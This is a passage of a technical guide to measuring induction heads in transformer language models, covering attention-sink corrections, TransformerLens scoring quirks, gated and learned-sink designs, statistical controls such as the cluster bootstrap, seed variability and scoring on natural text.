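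The unadjusted scores separate these heads but do not show that all three prefer the same target. For a 50-token block, uniform attention gives a score of 0.0136, so 0.04 is about three times the baseline and 0.0008 is far below it. A study should therefore report the score with BOS, the score without BOS and the sink mass. The score without BOS needs a control batch, as the ordinary score does.

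The averaging method can also change the result. Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to BOS and 0.81 to the target for half the queries, and 0.99 to BOS and 0.001 to the target for the other half. R averages the per-query ratios, 0.90 and 0.10, to get 0.50. Dividing total attention to targets by total attention outside BOS gives 0.89 instead, because the queries that attend almost entirely to BOS add little to either total. R describes how consistently the head prefers its target, while the pooled ratio mostly describes the queries where the head was active.

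Low numerical precision can also cause errors when the sink mass is close to 1. In 16-bit bfloat16, 0.999 rounds to 1, so subtracting it from 1 gives zero and the division fails. It is safer to compute attention in 32-bit precision and sum the weights outside BOS directly.

The score without BOS is especially useful for comparing training checkpoints. In three models with about 1 billion active parameters, Xu found that induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, and that strong first-token attention formed later. If an induction head's sink grows after the head has learned to match, its ordinary score can fall while its preference among the other tokens, and therefore its score without BOS, stays the same.

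### How exclude_bos behaves in TransformerLens

The exclude_bos option in detect_head doesn't compute R. With the "mul" measure, TransformerLens sets column 0 of the attention pattern to zero, but the denominator still includes the rest of the attention from the first copy of the block, so the result depends on where the head attends when there is no earlier copy to match.

An ideal induction head that attends only to BOS during the first copy scores 1, because the first copy drops out of the calculation, while one that attends to the current token there scores 0.5. The head with 0.95 on BOS and 0.04 on the target has R = 0.80, but it scores 0.40 if it also puts 0.95 on BOS during the first copy, and 0.78 if it puts 0.999 there. Ranking heads by this score would favour those that attend to BOS during the first copy over equally good induction heads that attend elsewhere.

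With "abs", the option leaves column 0 out of the comparison but doesn't rescale the remaining attention. On two copies of a 50-token block, a head that always attends to BOS then scores 0.505, because it matches the empty rows perfectly. The head with 0.04 on the target scores 0.520 if it attends only to BOS in the first copy. A head that never attends to an induction target can therefore score near one half.

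The "mul" code also modifies the stored attention pattern in place. If a user passes in a saved cache of the model's activations, the BOS column is zero for every scored head after the call. Any sink mass calculated from that cache afterwards will be 0, and a later call with the option off will still leave out BOS. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the sink mass first or passing a copy of the cache. The option always removes position 0, even if the token there isn't BOS.

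### Removing or replacing the first token

Rescaling changes only the calculation for one head, while removing BOS from the input can affect every layer. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that attention patterns became much smoother without BOS. A lower induction score without BOS could therefore come from changes in earlier layers. Running the test both with and without BOS is still worthwhile, because a large difference shows that the score depends on how the input begins.

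Replacing BOS is easier to interpret than deleting it, because every lag and query position stays the same. The replacement should be an ordinary token that doesn't appear in the block, since otherwise position 0 could be both a sink and part of a match. Guo and colleagues note that the first token doesn't have to be BOS to act as a sink. In their pre-training runs, Barbero and colleagues found that sinks formed regardless of how they included BOS in the data, but that always placing it first changed how the model built them. The effect of a replacement therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

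| Result after replacing BOS | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Position 0 keeps its attention and the induction score stays the same | The head rests on the first position, whatever token is there |
| Attention moves to another position and the induction score stays the same | The head has found a different sink |
| Sink mass falls and the induction score rises | BOS was drawing attention away from the target |
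| Sink mass and induction score both fall | Earlier layers may have stopped working normally, so the test can't settle whether the head does induction |

The properties of the first token help explain why a replacement can work. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its representation doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that its key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. This alignment makes up for the short length and gives the first token a high attention score. Another token in that position can get a similarly high score if the model learned to give the position these properties.

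### Searching for sinks at other positions

A sink mass measured only at position 0 misses sinks elsewhere. In Llama 2, for example, a delimiter can be a sink. Gu and colleagues generalise their measure to any position k by averaging over the queries that can attend to it:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k}^{T-1} A[i,k]$$

This average covers few queries near the end of the sequence, and at the last position it is a single weight, the token's attention to itself. A search should therefore skip positions with fewer than perhaps 20 later queries.

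Su and colleagues describe another criterion, which compares the total attention a token receives with the average total over all tokens. They give 1,000 times the average as an example threshold. Each of the T rows sums to 1, so the average total is always 1 and no token's total can exceed T. On a 101-token test sequence, a threshold of 1,000 would miss even a head that puts all its attention on BOS. Average attention with a threshold of 0.3 is more suitable for short tests.

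Induction can't easily be mistaken for a sink in this search. In a block that appears twice, each target is correct for only one query, so even perfect induction gives that target low average attention unless few queries follow it. A sink is more likely to be mistaken for induction, since a sink inside the block is also the induction target for one query. If every query in the second copy of a 50-token block gives 0.9 of its attention to a delimiter in the first copy, that alone adds 0.018 to the induction score, which is more than the even-attention baseline.

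The researcher can exclude both this column and column 0, and drop the query whose target is this column. It probably also helps to leave very common tokens out of the block, as Olsson and colleagues do, because punctuation and words with little meaning are typical sinks.

### Models with learned sinks or gates

Some recent models don't need a token to serve as a sink. GPT-OSS gives each head a learned number that enters the softmax denominator but has no value vector. If z_j is the attention score for position j and s is the learned number, then

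$$A[i,j] = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_m \exp(z_m) + \exp(s)}$$

In a model with a learned sink, the weights on the tokens sum to less than 1, and the missing part is the sink mass. Measuring column 0 would find little or no sink. The "mul" measure would also behave differently, because it divides by the sum of the token weights, which leaves out the learned sink. A researcher who compares such a model with an older one should either exclude BOS from the older model's score or include the sink in both.

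Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output at each position by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the residual stream. The attention weights still sum to 1, so a head could put 0.90 of its attention on the target while a gate of 0.01 removes nearly all of its output. The ordinary induction score would then greatly overstate how much the head contributes.

Fu and colleagues propose a measure, G, for all these designs. It equals 1 minus the sink mass in models with ordinary or learned sinks, and the gate value in gated models. Multiplying G by the rescaled attention to the target gives a score comparable across designs.

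| Design | Sink mass | G | Comparable induction score for one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | A[i, 0] | 1 - A[i, 0] | A[i, target] |
| Learned sink | 1 minus the sum of the token weights | Sum of the token weights | A[i, target] |
| Gate | None by design | Gate value | Gate value × A[i, target] |

For ordinary and learned sinks, rescaling and multiplying by G cancel, leaving the original attention weight, so only the gated model needs a correction. A researcher should still check a gated model for attention on the first token, because if that token has a short value vector, an estimate based on the gate alone would overstate the head's output.

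Fu and colleagues measure a head's importance by averaging G over all tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, a few heads had consistently high values and many had low ones. This average could understate the importance of induction heads, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on its sink for 95% of tokens and performs strong induction on the other 5% would score only about 0.05. Measuring G separately for queries with and without a match would show the difference.

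### Strongest-pattern labels and separate screens

The same problem affects methods that give each head one label according to its strongest pattern. Xu reports that at least 70% of heads count as first-token heads in Pythia 410M, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The share is 78% in OLMo 1B, 54% in Pythia 1B and 20% in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. The label requires a selectivity of 30, which by the printed formula is about 12% of the head's attention, much less than the 30% that Gu and colleagues require.

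In Pythia 410M, Xu labelled the 80 heads whose output varied most with the input, and only one received the induction label. A separate screen of all 384 heads found 11 with induction selectivity above 50, the highest being 203. Removing all 11 reduced accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to zero.

The labels explain only part of this difference, because the ranking also left out some of the heads. Only three of the 11 were among the 30 highest-ranked heads, and only one of those 30 had the induction label, so at least two of the three had another label or none. The first-token label hid L11H14, the earlier example of a head that combines a sink with induction.

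A head can pass an induction test even when a tool reports it mainly as a sink. The software tutorial *05 induction heads* classified the heads of Llama-3.2-1B on the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and labelled 510 of 512 as first-token heads. A separate induction test found three notable heads, with scores of 0.891, 0.890 and 0.668. Since only two heads lacked the first-token label, at least one of these three must also have been labelled a first-token head.

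The sentence is also a poor test for sinks. It has about ten tokens, including BOS, so a head that spread its attention evenly would average 0.29 on the first token, almost the 0.3 threshold the tutorial used. Running each test on suitable input and keeping all of a head's scores would avoid inflating the sink count and having to choose between two labels that can both be correct.

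## Why one batch of inputs is not enough

A score from one batch of inputs can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise comes from the random tokens in the batch, and it shrinks with more sequences. Bias comes from what all the sequences share, such as their length or first token, and adding more sequences of the same kind doesn't reduce it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages its induction scores over 1,000 random sequences. That makes the noise very small, but a fixed-lag head could still score 1 if all 1,000 sequences had the same period.

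Bias can also make a result look more reliable than it is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected important heads under several prompt layouts, with five random seeds for each. Under the FRONT layout, all five seeds gave the same single head. Under BACK, all five gave the same 12 heads, which did not include the FRONT head. A researcher who tried only one of these layouts would have seen all five seeds agree and had no reason to suspect that the other layout would give different heads.

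The results varied more with a random layout. Overlap between the three random-layout sets listed in the paper, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of members two sets share divided by the number that appear in either), ranged from 0.56 to 0.86. But the results were also more complete, because each set contained the FRONT head and at least three of the BACK heads.

A typical batch holds many things constant, and each puts a different conclusion at risk.

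| Held constant | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|
| Period | The head matches tokens and doesn't just attend a fixed distance back |
| Total length | A threshold or error rate also applies to shorter and longer inputs |
| Query position | The head behaves the same way throughout a sequence |
| First token | The score describes the head and not the way the input begins |
| Token range | The head matches rare and common tokens equally well |
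| Layout or template | The same heads matter when the input has a different arrangement |
| Random tokens | The head does the same thing on natural text |
| Number format | Very small attention weights, and ratios that use them, are accurate |
| Trained model | The head has the same role in another training run |

A significance test does not protect against these biases. In Balogh's study, L3H0 attended more to repeated words than to random positions, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰, but its apparent capacity curve was an artefact of sequence length.

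### Counting sequences instead of positions

The noise in a single batch is easy to underestimate. A batch of 20 sequences with 50 scored positions each provides 1,000 attention weights per head, but weights from the same sequence tend to be correlated because all 50 queries share the same block and competing tokens. For example, if one token in the block acts as a sink, it can take attention from every later query.

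The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variance in the weights that comes from differences between sequences. With N sequences of m positions each, the data carry as much information about the average as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent values. If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 weights are worth 1,000/10.8, or about 93. Suppose the individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.02 around the score, when the correct interval is about ±0.06.

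Adding positions to each sequence hardly helps. With 100 positions per sequence instead of 50, the 20 sequences would count as 96 independent values, and the limit is N/ρ = 100, however many positions are added. Keeping 50 positions and doubling the number of sequences to 40 would give 185. At the same correlation, the 750 queries that Olsson and colleagues score in ten sequences would count as about 47 independent values, and the 750 that Crosbie and Shutova score in five would count as about 24.

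A researcher can resample whole sequences, a method known as the cluster bootstrap, to get a correct interval without estimating ρ.

1. From the N sequences in the batch, draw N with replacement. Keep all the positions of each sequence together, along with its control sequence if there is one.
2. Recalculate the score of every head on this new set.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. For each head, the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

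Using the same draws for all heads also shows how stable the ranking is. A head that ranks in the top ten in 1,990 of the 2,000 sets is a much safer choice than one that does so in 1,100.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few sequences because it only resamples the sequences already collected. With five sequences, its interval is too narrow. A t-distribution interval calculated from the five sequence averages would be about 60% wider. Both intervals measure only sampling noise. If every sequence has a period of 50, neither interval shows how the results would change with other periods.

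### Testing a thousand heads at once

If a researcher flagged every head in Llama-3-8B that scored above the 99th percentile of a null distribution, about ten of the 1,024 heads would pass by chance even if none did induction. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a level of 0.05 and 1,024 heads, each head needs a p-value below about 0.00005. The random-target null in Xu's study uses 500 draws, so the smallest p-value it can give is 1/501, or about 0.002. Reaching the Bonferroni level would take at least 20,479 draws.

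Comparing each head with the highest value in the whole model needs far fewer draws. The content contrast suits this method because every repeated sequence has its own control. If repetition made no difference to a head, the difference between the two members of a pair would be equally likely to have either sign. The researcher therefore flips the signs of randomly chosen pairs, recalculates the contrast for all heads and records the highest. After 500 rounds, a head whose real contrast exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant at the 0.05 level, corrected for the number of heads. Dividing each contrast by its standard error first is better, because otherwise a few noisy heads would determine the threshold for all the others.

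This test also needs enough sequences. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03, while 20 pairs allow more than a million. But with thousands of sequences, even a contrast of 0.001 can be statistically significant, so a study should also set a minimum size for the contrast.

Random controls can be as noisy as the scores. Xu compares removing induction heads with removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In one control on Pythia 1B, removing the random heads raised accuracy on the induction test from 4% to 36%. Eight other random choices of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%, and Xu couldn't find a consistent mechanism behind the large increase.

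Xu recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and says one is enough when the effect is small. But a single choice can't show whether the effect is usually small. In OLMoE 1B-7B, where the baseline was 4.8%, the original control gave 6.6%, but other controls reached 15.6%. Running several random choices every time avoids this problem.

### Why the highest scores fall on new data

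Choosing the highest-scoring heads and reporting the same scores introduces another error. A head can rank near the top because it does more induction than the others, or because noise in this batch raised its score. A new batch has different noise, so the average score of the chosen heads usually falls.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 1,024 heads have a true score of 0.10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The top ten heads would average about 0.15 and the highest would score about 0.165, so they would look like a small group of specialised heads. On a new batch, those ten heads would average about 0.10. If one head had a true score of 0.90, far above the rest, it would rank first whatever the noise, so its score would drop by almost nothing on a new batch. The problem is therefore worst for heads with middling scores near a threshold, and the number of induction heads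 a study reports often depends on them.

The solution is to select heads on one batch and score them on another. The same applies to anything else the researcher chooses by looking at results, including the threshold, the layers and the period. Xu chose the selectivity threshold of 50 on Pythia 410M and checked it on three other models, where the heads above the threshold accounted for 94%, 95% and 100% of the full effect. This is good evidence that the threshold wasn't tailored to one model.

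Splitting one batch in half removes the selection effect. But the inputs in both halves have the same length, first token and token range, so the second half can't reveal a bias that affected the first.

### Labels and circuits on different inputs

Xu tested whether head labels depend on the query position. The original labels for a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters came from attention at position 255, the last in each sequence. Xu repeated the classification at positions 50, 100, 150, 200 and 255.

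| Label at position 255 | Heads | Same label at all five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to itself | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Previous token | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| Induction | 5 | Not tested |

Xu describes the changed labels as position-specific noise, mostly confusion between attending to the current token and to the previous one. But a batch of 2,000 sequences should have very little sampling noise, so a label that changes with the query position more likely reflects a bias of the single-position test. More sequences ending at position 255 would not have revealed that bias. The percentages are also rough, since seven heads out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 94%.

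Xu left out the induction heads because their label is tied to a particular position. In this batch only the last token repeats an earlier one, so an induction head has nothing to match at the other four positions. Placing the second A at position 50, 100, 150 or 200 would make the test possible. The test would be worth running because these labels matter most for induction.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied the tokens instead. They gave five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a copying task, such as continuing A B C D … A B C with D, and labelled each head as a previous-token, sink, induction or diffuse head. When they repeated this with newly drawn tokens, 77% to 87% of heads kept their label. Halving or doubling the labelling thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

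Much of the agreement could arise by chance, because most heads belong to two large classes. In Pythia 410M, 63% of heads were sinks and 29% were diffuse. Two sets of labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree on about 48% of heads. Overall agreement also depends very little on induction heads, which made up 2% of the heads in this model. If all eight lost their label, overall agreement would fall by only two percentage points. Studies should report the agreement for each class separately.

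The induction label in that comparison also used the duplicate-token target, as Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the correct target separately and found that switching to it changed the labels of about 13% of heads, roughly as many as a new draw of inputs changed in the best case.

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly study circuits, the sets of connections between components that a search method keeps because the task seems to need them. They searched for circuits using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common. In Pythia 1.4B, the attention connections in circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.30. Those from repeated searches within the same band overlapped by only 0.32, so nearly all of the apparent difference between bands was variation between searches. A researcher with a single circuit per band could easily have concluded,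 wrongly, that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways.

The circuits also worked about as well on tokens from other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. For these models, token range affected which connections the search selected much more than it affected how they did the task. Unlike the larger models, Pythia 70M copied only 30% of the rarest tokens correctly, compared with 67% of the most common ones. A low induction score on rare tokens in a very small model may therefore reflect a real limit of the model.

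Changing the template can have a larger effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate changes caused by resampling the data from those caused by rephrasing the prompts. They found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. A better scoring method made circuits more stable under resampling, but it can't make different templates use the same circuit. Averaging over more prompts from one template would give a more precise estimate of that template's circuit but no information about the other's.

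Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that circuits varied more across bootstrap samples of the same data than across newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. On average across GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, the Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which develops circuits with guaranteed stability under small changes to the dataset, nevertheless cites this line of work as evidence that circuits change markedly under paraphrasing.

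The averages cover different tasks, so they don't show which change matters more. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of their three tasks. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less variety than a new dataset of the same size. A paraphrase that keeps most of a prompt's structure may also have less effect than a new template.

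Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, an average Jaccard index of 0.8. This advice also applies to induction heads. The threshold is demanding for sets of ten heads, because two sets that share nine have an index of 0.82 (9/11) and two that share eight have 0.67. Induction scores may be more stable than circuits, since researchers can read attention weights directly, whereas fast circuit searches approximate the effect of removing each connection. But choosing heads by score still requires a cut-off, and a small change in score can move a head across it.

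### The same architecture trained again

Even if a head's label holds on every input, it applies to only one trained model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories, changing only the random seed. The training text included a task in which the model had to repeat a code word given earlier. All six models learned the task, but the heads whose output varied most with the code word were different in each.

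| Seed | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| 42 | Four in layer 0 |
| 271 | Two in layer 6, two in layer 7 |
| 149 | Four in layer 6, one in layer 7 |
| 256 | One in layer 5, two in layer 6, two in layer 7 |
| 123 | One in layer 5, two in layer 6, three in layer 7 |
| 314 | Three in layer 5, two in layer 7 |

In the seed-42 model, removing the four heads selected for that seed reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing the heads at the positions selected for seed 271 left it at 84%. The reverse test was less clear. In the seed-271 model, removing its own selected heads reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%, and removing the heads at the layer-0 positions selected for seed 42 reduced it to 25%.

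Xu concludes that both models use those layer-0 heads and that only seed 271 also uses others in layers 6 and 7. However, the random control for seed 271 removed heads from layers 6 and 7, not layer 0. Removing any four heads from layer 0 might have done the same damage in that model. This seems quite possible, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and there is no obvious reason for heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 to have the same function in both models.

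Within a single training run, labels can be much more stable. The training data for Xu's 124-million-parameter model changed to a different collection of web text late in training, and the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the extra training. This was a fairly easy test, because the two collections were similar and the model was already well trained by then.

Comparing heads with the same number in different training runs makes the runs look more different than they are. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run. They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures and measured the cosine similarity between attention patterns on the same prompts, where 1 means the patterns are proportional. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity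 of the best matches was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads in the deeper models more similar across runs with almost no change in performance.

Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but the measure itself probably accounts for part of it. With few positions available, even very different heads have similar attention patterns. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly and another that always attends to the first token. The cosine similarity of their patterns is

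$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Two unrelated heads that both use the first token as a sink would also look alike at any length. A value of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that 70% of a head's function carries over to another run.

For induction, it would be more informative to compute the induction score in every training run and compare the number of high-scoring heads, their layers and their combined effect. This doesn't always require training new models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine public versions of Pythia-14M, which differ only in their random seed, to test whether heads that help with ambiguous words appear at similar times and places. Researchers could also compute induction scores on each version's 154 checkpoints.

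### Very small attention weights

The number format affects every sequence in every batch, so more data can't correct its errors. The 16-bit format float16 can't represent positive numbers below about 0.00000006, and it stores those below about 0.00006 with reduced precision. These limits don't matter for an induction score of 0.9, but they can distort a ratio with a tiny baseline. This is why Xu switched to 32-bit numbers for the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B.

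Averages can be wrong even when each weight is large enough for float16 to represent. Near 1, neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0004 to 1 gives 1. A running float16 total of 10,000 such weights would therefore stop at 1 instead of reaching 4, giving an average of 0.0001 instead of 0.0004. Many libraries avoid this by summing in 32-bit precision internally, but custom scoring code may not.

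The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can store far smaller numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. For both formats, the simplest check is to rerun a few sequences with the whole model in 32-bit precision and compare the scores and rankings. Converting the attention weights to 32 bits afterwards can't restore values that have become zero.

### A minimum design

A reasonable minimum is one batch for selecting heads and five for scoring them, each with a new random seed. The selection batch already mixes periods, and each of the last four scoring batches changes one more constant.

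| Batch | Design | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Periods of 24 to 48, BOS first, tokens of medium frequency | Which heads are candidates? |
| Scoring 1 | The same, with new sequences | How much of the score came from selection? |
| Scoring 2 | Periods of 100 to 200 | Does the head find distant matches? |
| Scoring 3 | 100 random tokens before the first copy | Does the score depend on query position? |
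| Scoring 4 | An ordinary token in place of BOS | Does the score depend on the first token? |
| Scoring 5 | Rarer tokens | Does the score depend on token range? |

Scoring batches 2 and 3 also make the sequences longer, so each batch needs its own control sequences of matching length.

The results for each batch should stay separate. Suppose a head scores 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.82 on the five scoring batches. The average is 0.72, and an interval from resampling all the sequences together could be narrow, but 0.72 doesn't describe the head in any condition. The head scores about 0.8 except when an ordinary token replaces BOS. For a claim about inputs in general, the five batches are only five observations, however many sequences each contains.

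The number of sequences needed depends on how much the sequence averages vary. If their standard deviation is 0.1, 40 sequences give a 95% interval of about ±0.03 for each batch. With a control for every sequence, the six batches contain 480 sequences in total, and the model needs to process each one only once to score all its heads.

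## Repeating the measurement on natural text

The scoring batches described so far consist of random tokens. Models see almost nothing like this in training, so a head may behave quite differently on ordinary text. But *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) notes that random tokens avoid confounds from normal token statistics. Ordinary text brings those confounds back, so a score on natural text can supplement the random-token score but can't replace it.

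### Errors in both directions

A head that looks like an induction head on random tokens may do something different in prose. For example, the name mover heads mentioned earlier copy names in ordinary sentences. When *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tested them on repeated random tokens, most of them also made the next token either more or less likely to be predicted.

Many heads probably serve more than one function. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. For example, head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) copies digits from earlier in a text and helps predict the strings of characters at the end of web links.

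The opposite error is to dismiss a head because it scores low on random tokens. Participants in REMIX, a research programme at Redwood Research, replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context despite low induction scores. The researchers didn't know what these heads were doing. It could be a form of induction that needs real words, or something else.

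*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives a clearer case. It identifies ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which carry an opinion from the prompt to the model's answer. On repeated random tokens, seven of the model's 1,024 heads count as induction heads because they pass thresholds for both prefix matching and copying, but none of the opinion heads do. The opinion heads work even when the opinion and the answer share no tokens, so a test of exact repetition would probably miss them.

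### Scoring attention on ordinary text

In ordinary text the repeats fall at irregular places, so the scoring code has to find them.

1. For each query position i, list the earlier positions m that hold the same token. Call this list M(i). Leave out m = i - 1, because the token after it is the query itself.
2. Keep the queries with at least one earlier occurrence. Call this set Q.
3. For each of these queries, add up the attention to the tokens that came right after the earlier occurrences, then average over the queries.

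$$S_{\text{nat}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{m \in M(i)} A[i,\,m+1]$$

In the text "the cat saw the dog and the", with BOS at position 0, the last "the" is at position 7 and the earlier ones are at positions 1 and 4, so the targets are "cat" and "dog". A head that puts 0.1 of its attention on "cat" and 0.6 on "dog" scores 0.7 on this query. It would score 0.6 if only the most recent occurrence counted. Summing counts the token after every earlier occurrence as correct, but it also raises the chance level, since uniform attention over the eight positions would put a total of 0.25 on the two targets. Saving the weight on each target separately is best, because heads differ in whether they attend more to earlier or later targets.

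The score needs a comparison with queries that have no match. For each query in Q, the researcher can find another query at about the same position whose token is equally common but hasn't occurred before, and measure its attention at the same lags. This works for moderately rare words but not for "the", because a long text has hardly any position where "the" is new.

Editing the text avoids this problem. The researcher replaces the earlier occurrences of the query token with other words of similar frequency and runs the model again. This removes the match but keeps the query, the targets and the lags the same. An odd word in the earlier sentence could also change the attention, so a useful control is to replace a neighbouring word instead and leave the match intact.

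### How repeats in ordinary text differ from random ones

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) describes repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token is the same as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only the second A and the second E have the same next token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

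On a repeated random block, reliability is close to 1. In ordinary text it is usually much lower, so a head that always attended to the old successor would often attend to the wrong word. Models seem to adjust for this. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature in a two-layer model that activates when "board" should come next because it followed the current token earlier. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the earlier pattern was present but the feature stayed inactive. In all 68, "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because induction more strongly supported another token.

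A good induction head can therefore have a modest score on prose. Suppose that 20% of repeated tokens have the same successor as before, and that a head can usually recognise these cases from the surrounding words. If it puts 0.9 of its attention on the target in those cases and 0.05 in the rest, its score is 0.22. Scoring these two groups of queries separately would show the difference.

Several kinds of head can also get a high score without matching tokens. The biggest risk is a head that attends to nearby tokens, because writers tend to reuse a word soon after its first use. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the last ten tokens of a 500-token context, and 30% of the scored queries have their only target in that range. The head scores 0.03, while a randomly chosen earlier position would get an average of 0.002, so the head would appear to favour induction targets by a factor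 of 15. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a random earlier token as its baseline, which leaves in place a confound that a baseline at the same lag as the target would remove.

Common words are another problem because they repeat most. An average over all queries in a long text mostly measures attention from "the", "of" and commas, which are poor predictors of the next word because so many different words can follow them. Averaging within each word first, and then across words, gives rarer words more influence. Tokenisers add to the imbalance by splitting long words into pieces that nearly always occur together. Aoyama and colleagues note that this inflates the number of repeated pairs.

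Meaning is harder to control for. After a second "New", the induction target is often "York", but a head that attends to related words would attend to it too. One could test for this by placing "York" elsewhere in the text, without "New" before it, and checking whether the head still attends to it.

Both frequency and reliability rise with passage length. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, more than 95% of passages of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair, while a passage of 1,024 tokens without one is very rare. Short passages also make large attention weights more likely by chance. In a simulation of random attention, a weight had to reach 0.35 in an eight-token context, and 0.16 in a 16-token one, to count as unusual at the 1% level.

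### A small batch of children's stories

*Through the Bottleneck* shows what a small batch of natural text can support. It tested 50 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12, with scores between 0.19 and 0.25. These scores are well above what a head would get by spreading its attention evenly over the available tokens, which halfway through a passage would be about 0.03 for one target and 0.09 for three. The model's strongest previous-token heads, which put at least 95% of their attention one position back, are not among the five. Attending to nearby tokens is therefore not enough by itself to produce such a score, though a head with a somewhat wider window might still do so.

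The result is reasonable evidence that these five heads respond to repeated tokens in short, simple stories. It is much weaker evidence that no other layer contains induction heads. A quarter of the model's original training data was source code, and a head that works mainly on code could be inactive on stories. A 64-token passage can't show whether a head finds matches hundreds of tokens back. The paper acknowledges that it analysed one model from one training run, used only such stories and had no matching model with standard attention for comparison. Running the random-token test on the same 192 heads would take little compute and could reveal induction heads that were missed in other layers.

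### Matches that are looser than a token

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the AI company Anthropic for examining attention heads on ordinary text. They computed an induction score for the heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 on a standard dataset. High-scoring heads in early layers often copied text literally. Heads in the middle layers did a looser kind of induction, which the score doesn't track because it counts only exact token matches.

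One middle-layer head matches words that rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from separate features and found that the query represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line and the key represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, so it differs from an ordinary induction head only in that it doesn't need an exact match. Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

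The natural-text score leaves out these cases. "Gleam" has no earlier occurrence, so it isn't in Q or counted in the average. If it were a control query, the head's attention to the line break could count as background and lower the contrast.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a related type of head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words. Suppose a text contains "the windowpane", which the tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane". At the next "the", an ordinary induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy. A concept induction head instead attends to "ane", the word's last token, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word. The standard score counts this as a miss because "ane" is two positions after "window".

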